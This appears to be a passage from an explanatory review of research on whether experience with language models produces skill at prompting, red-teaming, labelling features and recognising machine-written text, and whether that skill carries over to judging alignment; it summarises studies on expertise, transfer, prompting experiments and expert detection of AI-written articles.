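# Does experience with AI models produce measurable skill, and does that skill extend to judging alignment and risk?

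## When does experience become skill, and when does a skill carry over to other tasks?

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text. It responds with text to a prompt, which is the written instructions a person gives it. Some people have spent thousands of hours with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on language models, and many of them believe this has taught them something newcomers lack. Psychologists have studied similar beliefs in other occupations for more than a century, with mixed results. Experience makes chess players, nurses and weather forecasters better at much of what they do, but it does little to improve stock picking or long-term political forecasting.

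Four tasks are good places to look for skill with language models because each can give a clear result within seconds or minutes. Prompting means wording a prompt so that the model does what the person wants. Recognising model text means telling, from the words alone, whether a person or a model wrote a passage. Red-teaming means trying to make a model fail or misbehave so that someone can measure the failure or fix it. Red-teamers often look for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. The fourth task is labelling features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that researchers try to match to concepts people can name. The labeller reads passages where a pattern is strong, proposes a name such as "legal French", and can then check whether the name predicts the pattern's strength on new passages.

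A practitioner has substantial hands-on experience of the task, and a novice has little or none. Researchers draw the line differently (by hours of use, months in a job, or self-rating), which makes their results harder to compare even when they use the same terms.

Skill at these tasks would be useful in itself, but it would matter more if it also helped people make harder judgments, such as how well aligned a model is (the degree to which it pursues what its developers and users intend). Someone whose job is to break models will eventually be asked whether a model is safe, and perhaps how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Whether experience equips that person to answer depends on how experience becomes skill and how far that skill carries over to other tasks.

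### The conditions for a trustworthy intuition

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein both spent much of their careers studying intuitive judgment, Kahneman through experiments in which it went wrong and Klein through professionals, such as firefighting commanders, whose intuitions went right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to map their disagreement and found that they agreed on most points. Both accepted Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition: a cue in the situation brings back something the expert has stored in memory, and that memory supplies the answer.

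For experience to become skill, the environment must contain cues that reliably indicate what the expert wants to know, which Kahneman and Klein call high validity. The person must also have had an adequate chance to learn those cues, which takes prolonged practice and prompt, unambiguous feedback on whether a judgment or action was right.

In one of their examples, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they knew. Researchers identified the cues by asking them about particular cases. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers wrote a training programme for new staff. So a person who claims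 a feel for language models and cannot explain it may still have a real skill. But being unable to explain it is not evidence of skill, since people without skill are even less likely to know where their hunches come from.

An environment with high validity can still involve chance. Poker players get better at finding favourable bets, but a favourable bet can still lose. A language model can also give a good reply to a prompt on one attempt and a poor one on the next, so users learn very little from a single attempt and have to notice what happens over many.

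More practice does not help much where the cues are weak or absent. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, who were no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. They also cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared human judgment with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the two did about equally well in 65, and the humans did better in 8. Much of the rules' advantage came from giving weak cues the same weight every time, which people fail to do when they are tired or distracted.

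The account is hard to apply in advance. Nobody knew how Tetlock's study would come out before he ran it, and Kahneman and Klein concede that it is not always easy to determine how valid an environment is. This limits the account's usefulness for a task as new as labelling features. Researchers can check the two conditions, for example by finding out whether people ever learn that they were wrong, but they still need to test performance.

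Asking people how confident they are does not replace it either. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt strongly that he was getting to know each one, and the feeling persisted even after statistics from the training school indicated that the assessments were close to worthless. He called this the illusion of validity.

A professional can also be expert at some parts of a job and poor at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and regard it as the normal case. They draw on James Shanteau's 1992 review of which occupations show real expertise. Livestock judges, astronomers and test pilots did well, while stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared in both groups. An auditor may be reliable on accounts receivable and much less so on signs of fraud. A financial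 analyst may judge a firm's commercial prospects well but be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced.

Both professionals and onlookers have trouble seeing where a professional's skill ends. Klein had in mind engineers, weather forecasters and logistics specialists, who typically refuse questions outside their competence, perhaps because they work with standard methods, get clear feedback and directly suffer the consequences of their mistakes. Kahneman was thinking of psychotherapists, finance professionals and intelligence analysts, who get ample feedback on short-term questions but only sparse, late and ambiguous feedback on long-term ones, so the confidence they earn on short-term questions spreads to long-term ones. An experienced red-teamer could fit either description, because a failed jailbreak is obvious at once but a mistaken opinion about a model's alignment may have no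 consequences for the red-teamer for years.

### Kind and wicked environments

Some environments teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment kind if it provides accurate and reliable feedback, and wicked if feedback is missing or biased. His example of a kind environment, retold in Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), is a meteorologist's. The meteorologist knows how weather systems develop, has current data, and soon sees whether it rained. Kahneman and Klein retell his example of a wicked one, in which an early twentieth-century physician had hunches about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue but did not wash his hands in between, so he infected the patients he suspected, and their illnesses seemed to confirm his hunches.

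People can make a harmless version of the same error when they write prompts. Suppose a user adds "think carefully" to every prompt, gets a good reply eight times in ten, and concludes that the phrase works. The model might have done just as well without it. Because she never leaves it out, she can't tell whether it helps, even though she gets feedback quickly.

Hogarth later restated the distinction with Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer, in an abstract quoted in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (Brooker, 2019). In this version, a learning environment is kind if the setting where people acquire information closely matches the setting where they use it, and wicked if it does not. This is more useful for language models because it covers cases where the feedback during learning is perfectly good. A red-teamer, for example, learns from failures she provoked while testing a current model. If she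 then predicts how that model will act when nobody is provoking it, or how its successor will act, she is using what she learned in a different setting.

The other tasks differ in how much valid feedback people get. Outside a test, readers seldom find out who wrote a passage. A labeller gets valid feedback only if someone checks the label against passages the labeller has not seen. Without that check, the labeller may spend months giving patterns plausible but wrong labels.

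### How far a skill travels

Transfer means applying a skill learned in one task to another. In near transfer, the tasks are similar, as when a mechanic who knows one model of car repairs the next year's model. In far transfer, the tasks are dissimilar, as when a school teaches chess in the hope of improving mathematics marks.

*The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (Thorndike and Woodworth, 1901) reports the small experiments that shaped this debate. A handful of people practised judging the size of paper shapes, the length of lines and the weight of small objects, and learned the true value after each guess. Before and after this practice, they also judged things somewhat different from those they practised on. W. practised on lines between half an inch and an inch and a half long until his total error fell to 22 per cent of its starting value, but his total error on lines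 of 6 to 12 inches rose from 7.5 inches to 11. T. improved about as much on the short lines and did not change at all on the long ones. But C., who practised on lines of 6 to 12 inches, cut her error on lines of 15 to 24 inches from 31 inches to 9.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded from this unevenness that improvement spreads through specific things the two tasks have in common, which a given person may or may not pick up. If practice had strengthened a general power of discrimination, the benefit should have been wide and fairly even, since everyone trained in the same way. In a companion experiment, five people practised marking every printed word that contained both *e* and *s*. When they then looked for other pairs of letters, their accuracy improved most for *s* with *p* and *e* with *r*, on pages in the same style as before. Each of those pairs shares a letter with the practised pair.

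One of their subjects, N., had to judge areas in square centimetres, knowing little more than how a centimetre compares with an inch. On four of the smaller shapes, her average error was 22.7 square centimetres. She then looked for two minutes at sample areas of 1, 10, 50 and 100 square centimetres, and her error on those shapes fell to 8.8. A further 28 rounds of practice on rectangles reduced it only to 6.0. Most of her improvement came from information that anybody could have given her in two minutes. A gap in prompting skill between experienced users and newcomers might also come more from knowing a few tips than from trained perception.

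The best evidence of what experts store in memory comes from chess. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner positions from the middle of real games, each with 24 to 26 pieces. The players saw each board for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it from memory. On the first attempt, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the experimenters scattered the same pieces at random, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. Chase and Simon concluded that the master remembers more of a real position because he recognises familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and not because he has a better memory in general. He holds a few chunks in mind, while the beginner holds a few single pieces.

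With only three players, the experiment probably missed a small difference. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, pooled 24 studies with 903 participants in chess, music, programming, sport and other fields. Experts kept some advantage even on scrambled material. The correlation between expertise and recall was .41, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and it fell to .29 after a correction for unpublished weak results. For programmers who saw the lines of a program in random order, it was .36. These results fit the theory of chunks better than the textbook claim that experts lose their whole advantage on random material, because random arrangements contain a few familiar groups by chance, and experts know more of them.

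Skill that relies on stored patterns is also narrow. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* describes a study by Bilalić and colleagues of players who specialise in particular openings. The specialists did worse by one standard deviation of skill in positions from openings they did not play, enough to bring a grandmaster down to the level of a master. A grandmaster playing at that level would still beat nearly everyone. A practitioner working with an unfamiliar language model might similarly lose some of their advantage but keep the rest.

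Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, attributed a century of inconclusive argument about far transfer to the failure to define how near or far apart two tasks are. They proposed nine dimensions along which tasks can differ. Three concern what a person carries over: the kind of skill, the change in performance that the researcher looks for, and how much the person must recall unprompted. Six concern the context: field of knowledge, physical place, time elapsed, purpose, social setting and medium. When a red-teamer moves from one company's chatbot to another's, the two tasks are close on nearly all of these dimensions. If she instead estimates how a model will behave unsupervised next year, the field of knowledge, the time and the purpose all change. Her performance is also measured differently, by whether her probability is correct rather than whether her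 attack succeeds.

Barnett and Ceci thought it was a mistake to compute a single average effect for far transfer. Others have done so, mostly for programmes that train memory or teach chess or music in the hope of raising general ability. Sala and Gobet's *Working memory training in typically developing children* combined 41 studies with 2,375 children. Training produced small to medium gains on other memory tasks, and the gains were larger the more a test resembled the training, much as one would expect if transfer depends on shared elements. Gobet and Sala's *Cognitive training* put the overall effect of far transfer at zero for cognitive training as a whole, with little or no true variation between kinds of programme. If they are right about the variation, the objection to averaging is weaker, because no kind of programme does much better than the average.

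The reanalysis *Near and far transfer* finds a significant effect of music lessons in the same data that had given Sala and Gobet a null result. It criticizes the original analysis for failing to separate near from far transfer properly and for leaving out near-transfer results for some groups of studies but not others. Barnett and Ceci had complained of a similar confusion.

These findings give only a reasonable starting presumption about experience with language models. The programmes in the meta-analyses tried to raise general abilities such as reasoning, usually in people with no special expertise. A red-teamer who turns to judging alignment brings factual knowledge about models as well as practised habits, and that knowledge may be something the two tasks share. Anyone who claims that the skill carries over should be able to name what red-teaming and judging alignment have in common.

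### Three ways to study experience

The simplest design gives experienced and new users the same test on the same day and compares their scores. It is cheap, and it can capture years of experience that no laboratory could reproduce. It can measure the gap between the groups, but it cannot show that experience caused the gap. The gap could be a selection effect, meaning that it exists because different people joined or stayed, even if nobody learned anything.

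An invented example shows the size of the problem. One hundred people take up red-teaming. Twenty are naturally good at it and break the model in 60 per cent of attempts, while the other eighty succeed in 20 per cent. Nobody gets better or worse. Failure is discouraging, so 64 of the eighty give up during the first year, compared with 4 of the talented twenty.

| | On the first day | After a year |
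|---|---|---|
| People who succeed in 60% of attempts | 20 | 16 |
| People who succeed in 20% of attempts | 80 | 16 |
| Average success rate | 28% | 40% |

A researcher who now compares the 32 survivors with a fresh intake of the same mix will find 40 per cent for the survivors and 28 per cent for the new intake. The 12-point gap is real, and an employer who wants the better red-teamers should hire the survivors, but practice contributed nothing to the gap.

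Dropping out can also hide learning. Suppose everyone improves by 5 percentage points during the year, but other firms hire away 16 of the 20 talented people, and 16 of the 80 others leave. The 4 remaining talented people succeed in 65 per cent of attempts and the 64 others in 25 per cent, for an average of about 27 per cent. Newcomers succeed in 28 per cent, so the comparison shows no benefit from experience even though everyone learned.

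Researchers can deal with this by following people over time and comparing each person's score with their own earlier one. In the first example, every individual's record would be flat. Averaging everyone present each month would not help, since that average climbs from 28 to 40 per cent as the weaker people leave. But other things also change over a year. Developers replace the model, and the new one may be harder or easier to break. People also get used to the test. Thorndike and Woodworth had eight people take three of their word-marking tests twice with no training in between. The second time, they needed only 95, 91 and 86 per cent of the original time, but the number of words they missed rose from 14 to 20, 8 to 10 and 36 to 48. A researcher who measured only speed would have reported this as progress, even though people had become more careless.

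To find out whether practice itself improves skill, a researcher has to assign it at random. Half the participants practise for some weeks while the rest do something else, and then everyone takes the same test. Random assignment spreads talent and motivation about evenly across the two groups, and both groups encounter the same models. If the comparison group does nothing during those weeks, the practice group may score higher merely because its members expect to. Sala and colleagues (2019) warn in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* that significant results from small samples have a good chance of being false positives, and that replications will mostly find smaller effects.

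When an experiment with random assignment finds a benefit, it shows that people can learn the task under good conditions. It doesn't show whether ordinary use teaches it, because an experimenter usually provides better feedback than daily work does. A null result after ten hours is also weak evidence about the effect of five years on the job. Researchers can't assign people five years of experience at random, so they depend on the weaker designs to study experience of that length. They can improve those designs by testing everyone at the start or by tracing the people who gave up. In the first example, testing the 68 who left would give an average of about 22 per cent for them and 28 per cent for the original hundred, the same as when the hundred began.

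## Do people who have used language models for longer write better prompts?

Long-standing users of Claude have somewhat more success with it than newer ones. In its March *Economic Index report*, Anthropic (2026), the company that develops Claude, grouped conversations from one week of February 2026 by when the user had signed up. Conversations with people who had joined at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed than the rest.

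Time since sign-up is a rough measure of experience. Someone who opened an account a year ago and rarely used it counts as experienced, while someone who used ChatGPT every day for three years and first tried Claude in January counts as new. These errors probably make the measured gap smaller than the true gap between people with a lot of practice and people with none.

### Other explanations for the gap

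Experienced users might simply ask for things that Claude does well, and their requests do differ from those of newer users. They were 7 percentage points more likely to use Claude for work, and the schooling needed to understand their prompts rose by almost a year for each extra year since they had joined. AI research and revising manuscripts were among the requests with the longest-standing users, while newer users more often asked for haikus, sports scores and party food ideas.

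To account for differences in tasks, Anthropic's researchers sorted the conversations into narrow categories, such as financial analysis and valuation of particular companies, and compared experienced users with newer ones within each category. The gap fell to about 3 points, so roughly 2 of the original 5 came from the mix of tasks. Those 2 points may still reflect what people learned about which tasks to give a model, but they are not evidence of better prompts.

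The researchers then also held constant which Claude model people used, their country, and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use. An experienced user who had picked a stronger model was now compared with a newer user of the same model. The gap rose slightly, to about 4 points, which means these differences had on balance made it look a little smaller.

These controls do not account for differences between users. An investment banker and a student in the same country may both ask the same model for a company valuation. If bankers started using Claude earlier than students did, the gap would remain even if nobody had learned anything. Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may be more technical. It also acknowledges survivorship bias, because its data exclude anyone who signed up a year ago and has since stopped using Claude. People who got poor results had more reason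 to leave, like the unsuccessful red-teamers in the earlier example. The published figures also do not follow individual users over time.

The researchers used Claude to judge whether each conversation had succeeded. This let them score conversations in bulk without reading them, but the scores are based only on what appears in the conversation. They don't reflect whether the code failed the next day or a manager rejected the report. Success is easier to recognise when people state their goal clearly, so a newcomer with a vague request might be satisfied even though the conversation looks inconclusive. The bias could also run the other way, because an experienced user who spots mistakes and complains about them may make a useful conversation look like a failure. Without scores from someone who checked the finished work, nobody can say how much of the 4 points comes from better work.

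Experienced users also went back and forth with Claude over a piece of work more often, and less often handed over a whole task with a single instruction. This was a surprise, because Anthropic had suggested a year earlier that sophisticated users would delegate more. People may have learned from disappointing results to stay involved, or those who joined early may have worked this way from the start.

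### What people learn in 25 minutes

*As Generative Models Improve, We Must Adapt Our Prompts* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) gives much firmer evidence that people change their prompts to suit a model and benefit from doing so. It reports a preregistered experiment, meaning that the researchers recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. They analysed the work of 1,893 people who tried to reproduce a picture using DALL-E, which generates images from written descriptions. Each person received one of 15 target pictures and had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts. After each prompt, they saw the result beside the target. DALL-E did not retain earlier attempts, so every prompt had to describe the whole picture. Everyone earned $4, and the best fifth earned another $8.

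The researchers randomly assigned people to DALL-E 2 or its more capable successor, DALL-E 3, without telling them which they had. They scored each prompt by generating ten pictures from it and measuring how similar these were to the target, using a neural network that represents pictures as lists of numbers. People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average, about a fifth of a standard deviation. This difference is small compared with the spread of scores, but a viewer can see it in the pictures.

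People using DALL-E 3 also wrote prompts that were 24 per cent (about seven words) longer, and the difference grew with each attempt. The proportion of nouns and adjectives was almost the same in both groups, which suggests that the extra words described more of the picture.

Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts through both generators to find out how much the longer prompts mattered. The scores below are relative to the DALL-E 2 group's prompts run on DALL-E 2.

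| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from people who had DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts from people who had DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0163 |

Along the top row, the prompts stay the same and only the generator changes. That gain of 0.0084 is 51 per cent of the total improvement, and the researchers attribute it to the model. Down the right-hand column, the generator stays the same and only the prompts change. That gain of 0.0079 is 48 per cent of the total, and they attribute it to prompting. (The shares add up to 99 because the two parts fall slightly short of 0.0164.)

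The split depends on whether the prompts or the generator change first. If the prompts change first, while everyone still has DALL-E 2, the gain is only 0.0020, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Nearly all the rest comes when the generator changes. Counted this way, prompting contributes about an eighth of the improvement, because the longer prompts helped only when the generator could use the extra detail. The figure of about half therefore measures how much of an upgrade's benefit people would lose if they kept their old prompts.

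Even that figure is uncertain. Jahani and colleagues describe the replay as an exploratory analysis. The p-value for the prompting effect was 0.024, so if prompting made no difference, a result at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in 40. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from close to zero to nearly twice the estimate.

A third group used DALL-E 3, but GPT-4, a language model, rewrote their prompts without their knowledge before the generator received them. The rewriting removed 58 per cent of the advantage of having DALL-E 3. This group would have done slightly better with unaltered prompts written for DALL-E 2. GPT-4 tended to add detail or change the phrasing, which is unhelpful to someone trying to match a particular picture, and people could not correct the changes because the new prompts were hidden from them.

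*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, a later paper by the same team, reports a second experiment alongside the first. This time, 1,857 people designed a logo from a short brief, such as one for a family brewery in Vermont that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. People with DALL-E 3 again wrote prompts about a quarter longer, but the change in prompting accounted for only about 7 per cent of the improvement, too little to distinguish from zero. Hidden rewriting did no measurable harm. A language model judged the logos in pairs, and people who judged some of the same pairs often disagreed with one another. Adapting a prompt may have helped little because there was no particular logo to aim for, or it may have produced small improvements that were hard to measure because judges disagreed.

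In the first experiment, people learned to prompt during the task itself. The task required no previous experience with AI tools, and random assignment gave each group a similar mix of beginners and experienced users. The groups had no reason to write different prompts on the first attempt, because nobody had yet seen what their generator could do. Differences between the groups' prompts appeared over the next few attempts. The benefit did not seem to go mainly to the best performers, because the researchers found no reliable trend in the prompting effect from low scores to high ones.

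If people can adjust to a new model in 25 minutes, years of use may add less than experienced users think. But the experiment did not compare people with different amounts of experience, so experienced users could still have an advantage beyond what everyone learns in a session. Matching a picture is also unusually easy to learn from, because anyone can see that the bridge is missing or the sky is the wrong colour. People who ask a language model to summarise a contract may be unable to tell what it left out.

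### When practice does not teach

Some people practise with a chatbot without getting better at writing prompts. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 30 novices into two groups of 15. The novices had little or no background in language technology, but they rated their familiarity with language models at 3 out of 7 on average, so many had presumably used one. For the test, they wrote prompts to recreate small applications, such as a travel adviser or a version of noughts and crosses. They could see how each original behaved but not its prompt. The applications had unusual features, such as crossing out the winning cells, that a model would include only if asked.

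One group watched a 20-minute video on good prompting and then practised on two applications with ChatGPT. The other group spent the same 40 minutes with a tutoring program designed to teach what Ma and colleagues call requirement-oriented prompt engineering, or ROPE. During training, people in this group listed what the application had to do rather than writing whole prompts, and the program pointed out anything missing, wrong or vague. For example, if someone wrote that keys should move the pieces in Tetris, the program might show a game in which the pieces could move upwards.

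Two of the researchers graded the tests. Each score was the average of the percentage of required features that the prompt described correctly and the percentage that appeared in the model's output. The ROPE group's score rose from 21.9 to 40.9 per cent. The other group started at 24.8 per cent and gained 0.7 points. An automatic tool that rewrites prompts raised the other group's gain to 7.3 points, still well below the ROPE group's 19.1.

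The group that practised with ChatGPT had fast feedback and plenty of tips, which is roughly how most people learn to write prompts. Ma and colleagues suspect that these people's first prompts left out so much that the output did not show them what to fix. The output was wrong in several ways at once and could change considerably after a small change in wording. At the end of the study, participants could revise one of their prompts after seeing the result. In the ChatGPT group, 5 people left the prompt alone, 8 made superficial changes and only 2 meaningfully changed their requirements, compared with 8 of the 15 people in the ROPE group. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skill include feedback that is both fast and unambiguous, and these novices had only fast feedback.

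The ROPE result has its own weaknesses. The groups were small and took the test immediately after training, and the test rewarded complete requirements, which is what the training taught. People in the ROPE group also spent longer on the final test (19 minutes against 14) and wrote much longer prompts, so some of the gain may have come from extra effort. Their omissions fell from 5.6 to 3.2 per person, but they made slightly more mistakes in what they included.

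Even after training, the best participant scored only 63 per cent. When Ma and colleagues piloted the tasks, novices averaged 28 per cent and expert performance earned full marks. That gap is far larger than any gain from the training, which suggests there is a lot of skill to acquire. But the pilots involved only ten people in total, and they cannot show how the experts became so good.

### Better prompts or more confidence?

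A single lesson in an ordinary class produced a less certain gain. In *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, Tran, Marwan and Price (2026) studied 55 engineering students, most in their first year, and randomly assigned whole sessions to one of two 45-minute lessons. One taught students to get a language model to write short programs, using a template for describing the input, the output and how to get from one to the other. The other taught them to read code. Before and after the lesson, students solved eight problems in which they saw only example inputs and outputs and had to describe the rule to a model in words.

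Students in the prompting lesson improved by 10.8 percentage points and the others by 1.1. After statistical adjustment, the estimated gain from the lesson was about three quarters of a problem, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from just below zero to about one and a half problems. The p-value was 0.056, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the result is consistent with the lesson having helped or having had no effect. Only the students in the prompting lesson had practised in the format of the test, so part of their advantage may have been familiarity with that format.

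Their confidence rose more clearly, by 35.4 points on a 100-point scale. The students who had learned to read code also felt considerably better at prompting, with a rise of 21.9 points, even though their prompting scores hardly changed. As with Kahneman's officer assessments, people can gain confidence without becoming more accurate.

*Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) measured confidence and prompting skill in an introductory programming course. Among 431 students, those whose confidence rose more also tended to improve more at prompting, with a correlation of .31. A student's growing confidence is therefore a weak sign of growing skill and no substitute for a test. These students had also just received instruction, so the correlation does not show how far an employer should believe an applicant who claims three years of experience with chatbots.

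Training in prompting had mixed results for professional writers. In *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering*, Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked journalists to write short texts with a language model before and after a prompting course. Afterwards, the journalists felt more expert but found the model less helpful. Subject specialists' opinions of the texts varied with the task's difficulty, while ordinary readers' opinions varied with the quality they were judging, such as how clear or engaging a text was.

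The lower rating for helpfulness might mean that the course taught journalists to notice the model's faults, or that it led them to expect more than the model could deliver. Some of the change may also have come from repeating the task. Still, the journalists' results resemble those of the logo experiment more than those of the ROPE study. Changes in prompting clearly helped when people had to reproduce a picture or an application and the researchers could check how close they came. The benefits were small or inconsistent for logos and news writing, where people judge quality by taste as well as accuracy.

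### Student groups with more and less experience

One study of the experience people already bring to a task found no reliable benefit from it. In *How does collaborative prompting behaviour develop and relate to effectiveness in problem-solving* (Christopoulos, Mystakidis and colleagues, 2026), 171 school and university students worked in 45 groups to solve a fictional murder, using any chatbot they liked. Each group had to find 11 pieces of evidence, describe them to the chatbot and decide who, if anyone, was guilty. A group could earn up to 100 points, with 40 for the right answer and up to 20 each for speed, correct use of the evidence, and the quality of its reasoning as rated by an observer.

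Each student had rated how long and how often they had used such tools, which gave an experience score from 0 to 10. The correlation between a group's average experience and its points was .14, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. The researchers had expected moderate experience to work best, reasoning that beginners lack skill and experienced users trust the tools too much, but they found no sign of this either.

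This is weak evidence that experience makes no difference. With 45 groups, an observed correlation of .14 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −.16 to .42, so experience could still have a substantial benefit. Individual students varied a good deal in experience, but friends with different amounts of it worked together, so the group averages barely differed. Only 11 of the 171 students had never used such a tool. A group with a low average could also have had one experienced member who wrote all its prompts.

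The result is also consistent with Anthropic's figures. A study of 45 groups could easily miss a difference of 4 percentage points in how often conversations succeed. The two studies also measure different things, because a group could reach the right answer through discussion after a poor reply from the chatbot.

More experienced groups found the tools easier to use, with a correlation of .58, but they showed no advantage in solving the case. Groups' confidence in their prompting correlated with their points at .87. But students gave these ratings after finishing the case, when they had some idea of how well they had done, and Christopoulos and colleagues warn against treating their confidence as a cause of their success.

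Groups that did better tended to send a higher proportion of prompts asking the chatbot to evaluate, organise or check information rather than to provide facts and explanations (a correlation of .40). Experience was almost unrelated to how often groups sent such prompts (.02), although the groups differed little in experience, which limits this finding too. On average, such prompts made up 40 per cent of what a group sent in the first half of the session and 68 per cent in the second. A group that understood the case sooner would have had more material to organise, so these prompts may partly have been a result of progress rather than its cause.

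### Knowing how to prompt and knowing the subject

Suppose a lawyer who has never used a chatbot and a heavy user with no legal training both ask one for a contract to rent out a flat. The lawyer knows to ask for a clause about the deposit and will notice if it is wrong. The heavy user may know to supply an example or to ask the model to list its assumptions. Either might end up with the better contract. If the lawyer does, her better prompt comes from her legal knowledge, since she has no experience with language models.

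Tran and colleagues measured students' programming experience as well as the benefit of a prompting lesson. They asked about courses taken, frequency of programming and comfort with programming tasks, and combined the answers into one score. Students who scored one standard deviation higher solved about 0.56 more of the eight problems, a statistically significant difference. The estimated benefit of the lesson was somewhat larger, at 0.76 problems, but less certain. Since no problem required students to write code, their programming knowledge presumably helped them describe what they wanted.

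Ma and colleagues tried to avoid testing specialist knowledge by choosing everyday tasks and familiar games. Even so, some people who did not know Connect 4 never tried a tied game, so they failed to ask for the message that should appear when nobody wins. Because the researchers assigned people to training at random, such gaps in knowledge should have been about equally common in both groups. The DALL-E experiment also used random assignment, and its participants needed little outside knowledge because they could see the target picture. The study of journalists compared the same people before and after a course, during which their knowledge of journalism is unlikely to have changed much.

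Prompting skill can also improve without a matching gain in programming skill. In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, brief instruction improved how students used prompts to learn, but the groups did not differ on the final programming exam.

The evidence that separates skill at prompting from knowledge of the subject all comes from studies of brief training or a single session. The two comparisons of people with more and less experience are less helpful. In the murder mystery, nobody had seen the case before, so the groups knew the same facts, but some people may have been better at reasoning about evidence. Anthropic compared users within categories of task, but the banker and the student can fall in the same category, and the banker may get better results because she knows finance. To separate prompting skill from subject knowledge, researchers would have to give long-standing and new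 users the same tasks in both familiar and unfamiliar subjects, and have someone other than the model mark the results. If the long-standing users kept their lead in unfamiliar subjects, that lead would be hard to attribute to subject knowledge.

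## Can frequent users recognise text written by a language model?

Most people do little better than guessing at telling whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a paper on Amazon reviews that accuse books of being machine-written, summarises earlier experiments. In six of these, with 4,600 participants in total, people judging self-descriptions were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Training people to spot text by GPT-3, a model from 2020, raised their accuracy only to about 55 per cent.

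*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) describes a few readers who do far better. The researchers paid freelancers to read 300 English nonfiction articles in five batches of 60. Half of each batch came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. A language model wrote the other half from the headline, subheading and approximate length of each published article, so readers couldn't use the topic to tell the two apart. For every article, the readers judged whether a person or a model had written it, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their judgement in a paragraph, without being told which judgements were wrong.

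Nine people judged the first batch, in which GPT-4o had written the machine-generated articles. Four, whom Russell and colleagues call nonexperts, either did not use language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. The five experts used them daily or weekly and had a lot of experience using them for work such as editing.

| First batch | Nonexperts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles caught | 56.7% | 92.7% |
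| Human articles wrongly flagged | about 52% | 3.3% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 4.39 |

(Russell and colleagues also give 4.0 per cent for the experts' false alarms, but the five individual scores average 3.3.)

The nonexperts caught slightly more than half of the AI articles, but they also flagged about half of the human ones. Their overall accuracy was about 52 per cent, yet they were nearly as confident as the experts.

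The nonexperts often relied on misleading cues. They took any fancy or uncommon word as a sign of AI, and they attributed anything in a neutral tone to a model, which led them to flag a lot of ordinary journalism. They also expected people to write more grammatically than models, when the reverse is true. The experts knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and noticed lists of exactly three things, quotations that all sounded alike, and vague, hopeful endings.

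Across the whole study, the experts mentioned vocabulary in 53 per cent of their explanations and sentence structure in 36 per cent. Vocabulary sometimes misled them, and they mentioned it in 31 per cent of their explanations for wrongly flagging a human article as AI-written, typically because the author had used a word like "crucial" or "delve".

### Choosing the experts

Russell and colleagues began with five readers from varied backgrounds. Four did about as well as chance at recognising AI text, but the fifth, who edited it every day, was almost perfect. To find more readers like this, the researchers recruited ten freelancers who often used language models, had edited AI text and had a professional background in writing or editing. Each took a test of five articles that at most two of the original five readers had judged correctly. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on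 to the rest of the first batch, where they needed 54 correct out of 60. The four who achieved this joined the original top scorer as the experts.

The experts' scores on the first batch were bound to be high, since anyone new who scored below 90 per cent was excluded. All ten recruits had the kind of experience that the paper's title links to the skill, yet six of them did not qualify. Some of the six may still have been good at the task, because a reader who judges 80 per cent of such difficult articles correctly would fail a five-article test about one time in four.

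The other four batches are a fairer test, because nobody had to leave after a poor result. The experts caught 85.5 per cent of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of the human ones. They were right about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent on the first batch, which is still far above chance. The nonexperts judged only the first batch, so the two groups can be directly compared only on that one.

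How often people used a model does not explain the difference between the groups. One nonexpert, who worked in finance and operations, used language models every day, while three of the experts used them only weekly. Working with words does not explain it either, because the other three nonexperts included a writer and a copywriter with little or no experience of models. The experts had both kinds of experience, which suggests that the skill comes from reading a model's prose closely. But the comparison covers only nine people, and the researchers chose five of them partly for their scores, so it cannot establish this.

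### Why five readers do better than one

The majority verdict of the five experts in Russell and colleagues' study was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, a piece by o1-pro about the search for a hidden planet. This result is better evidence of how well voting works than of how good each reader was.

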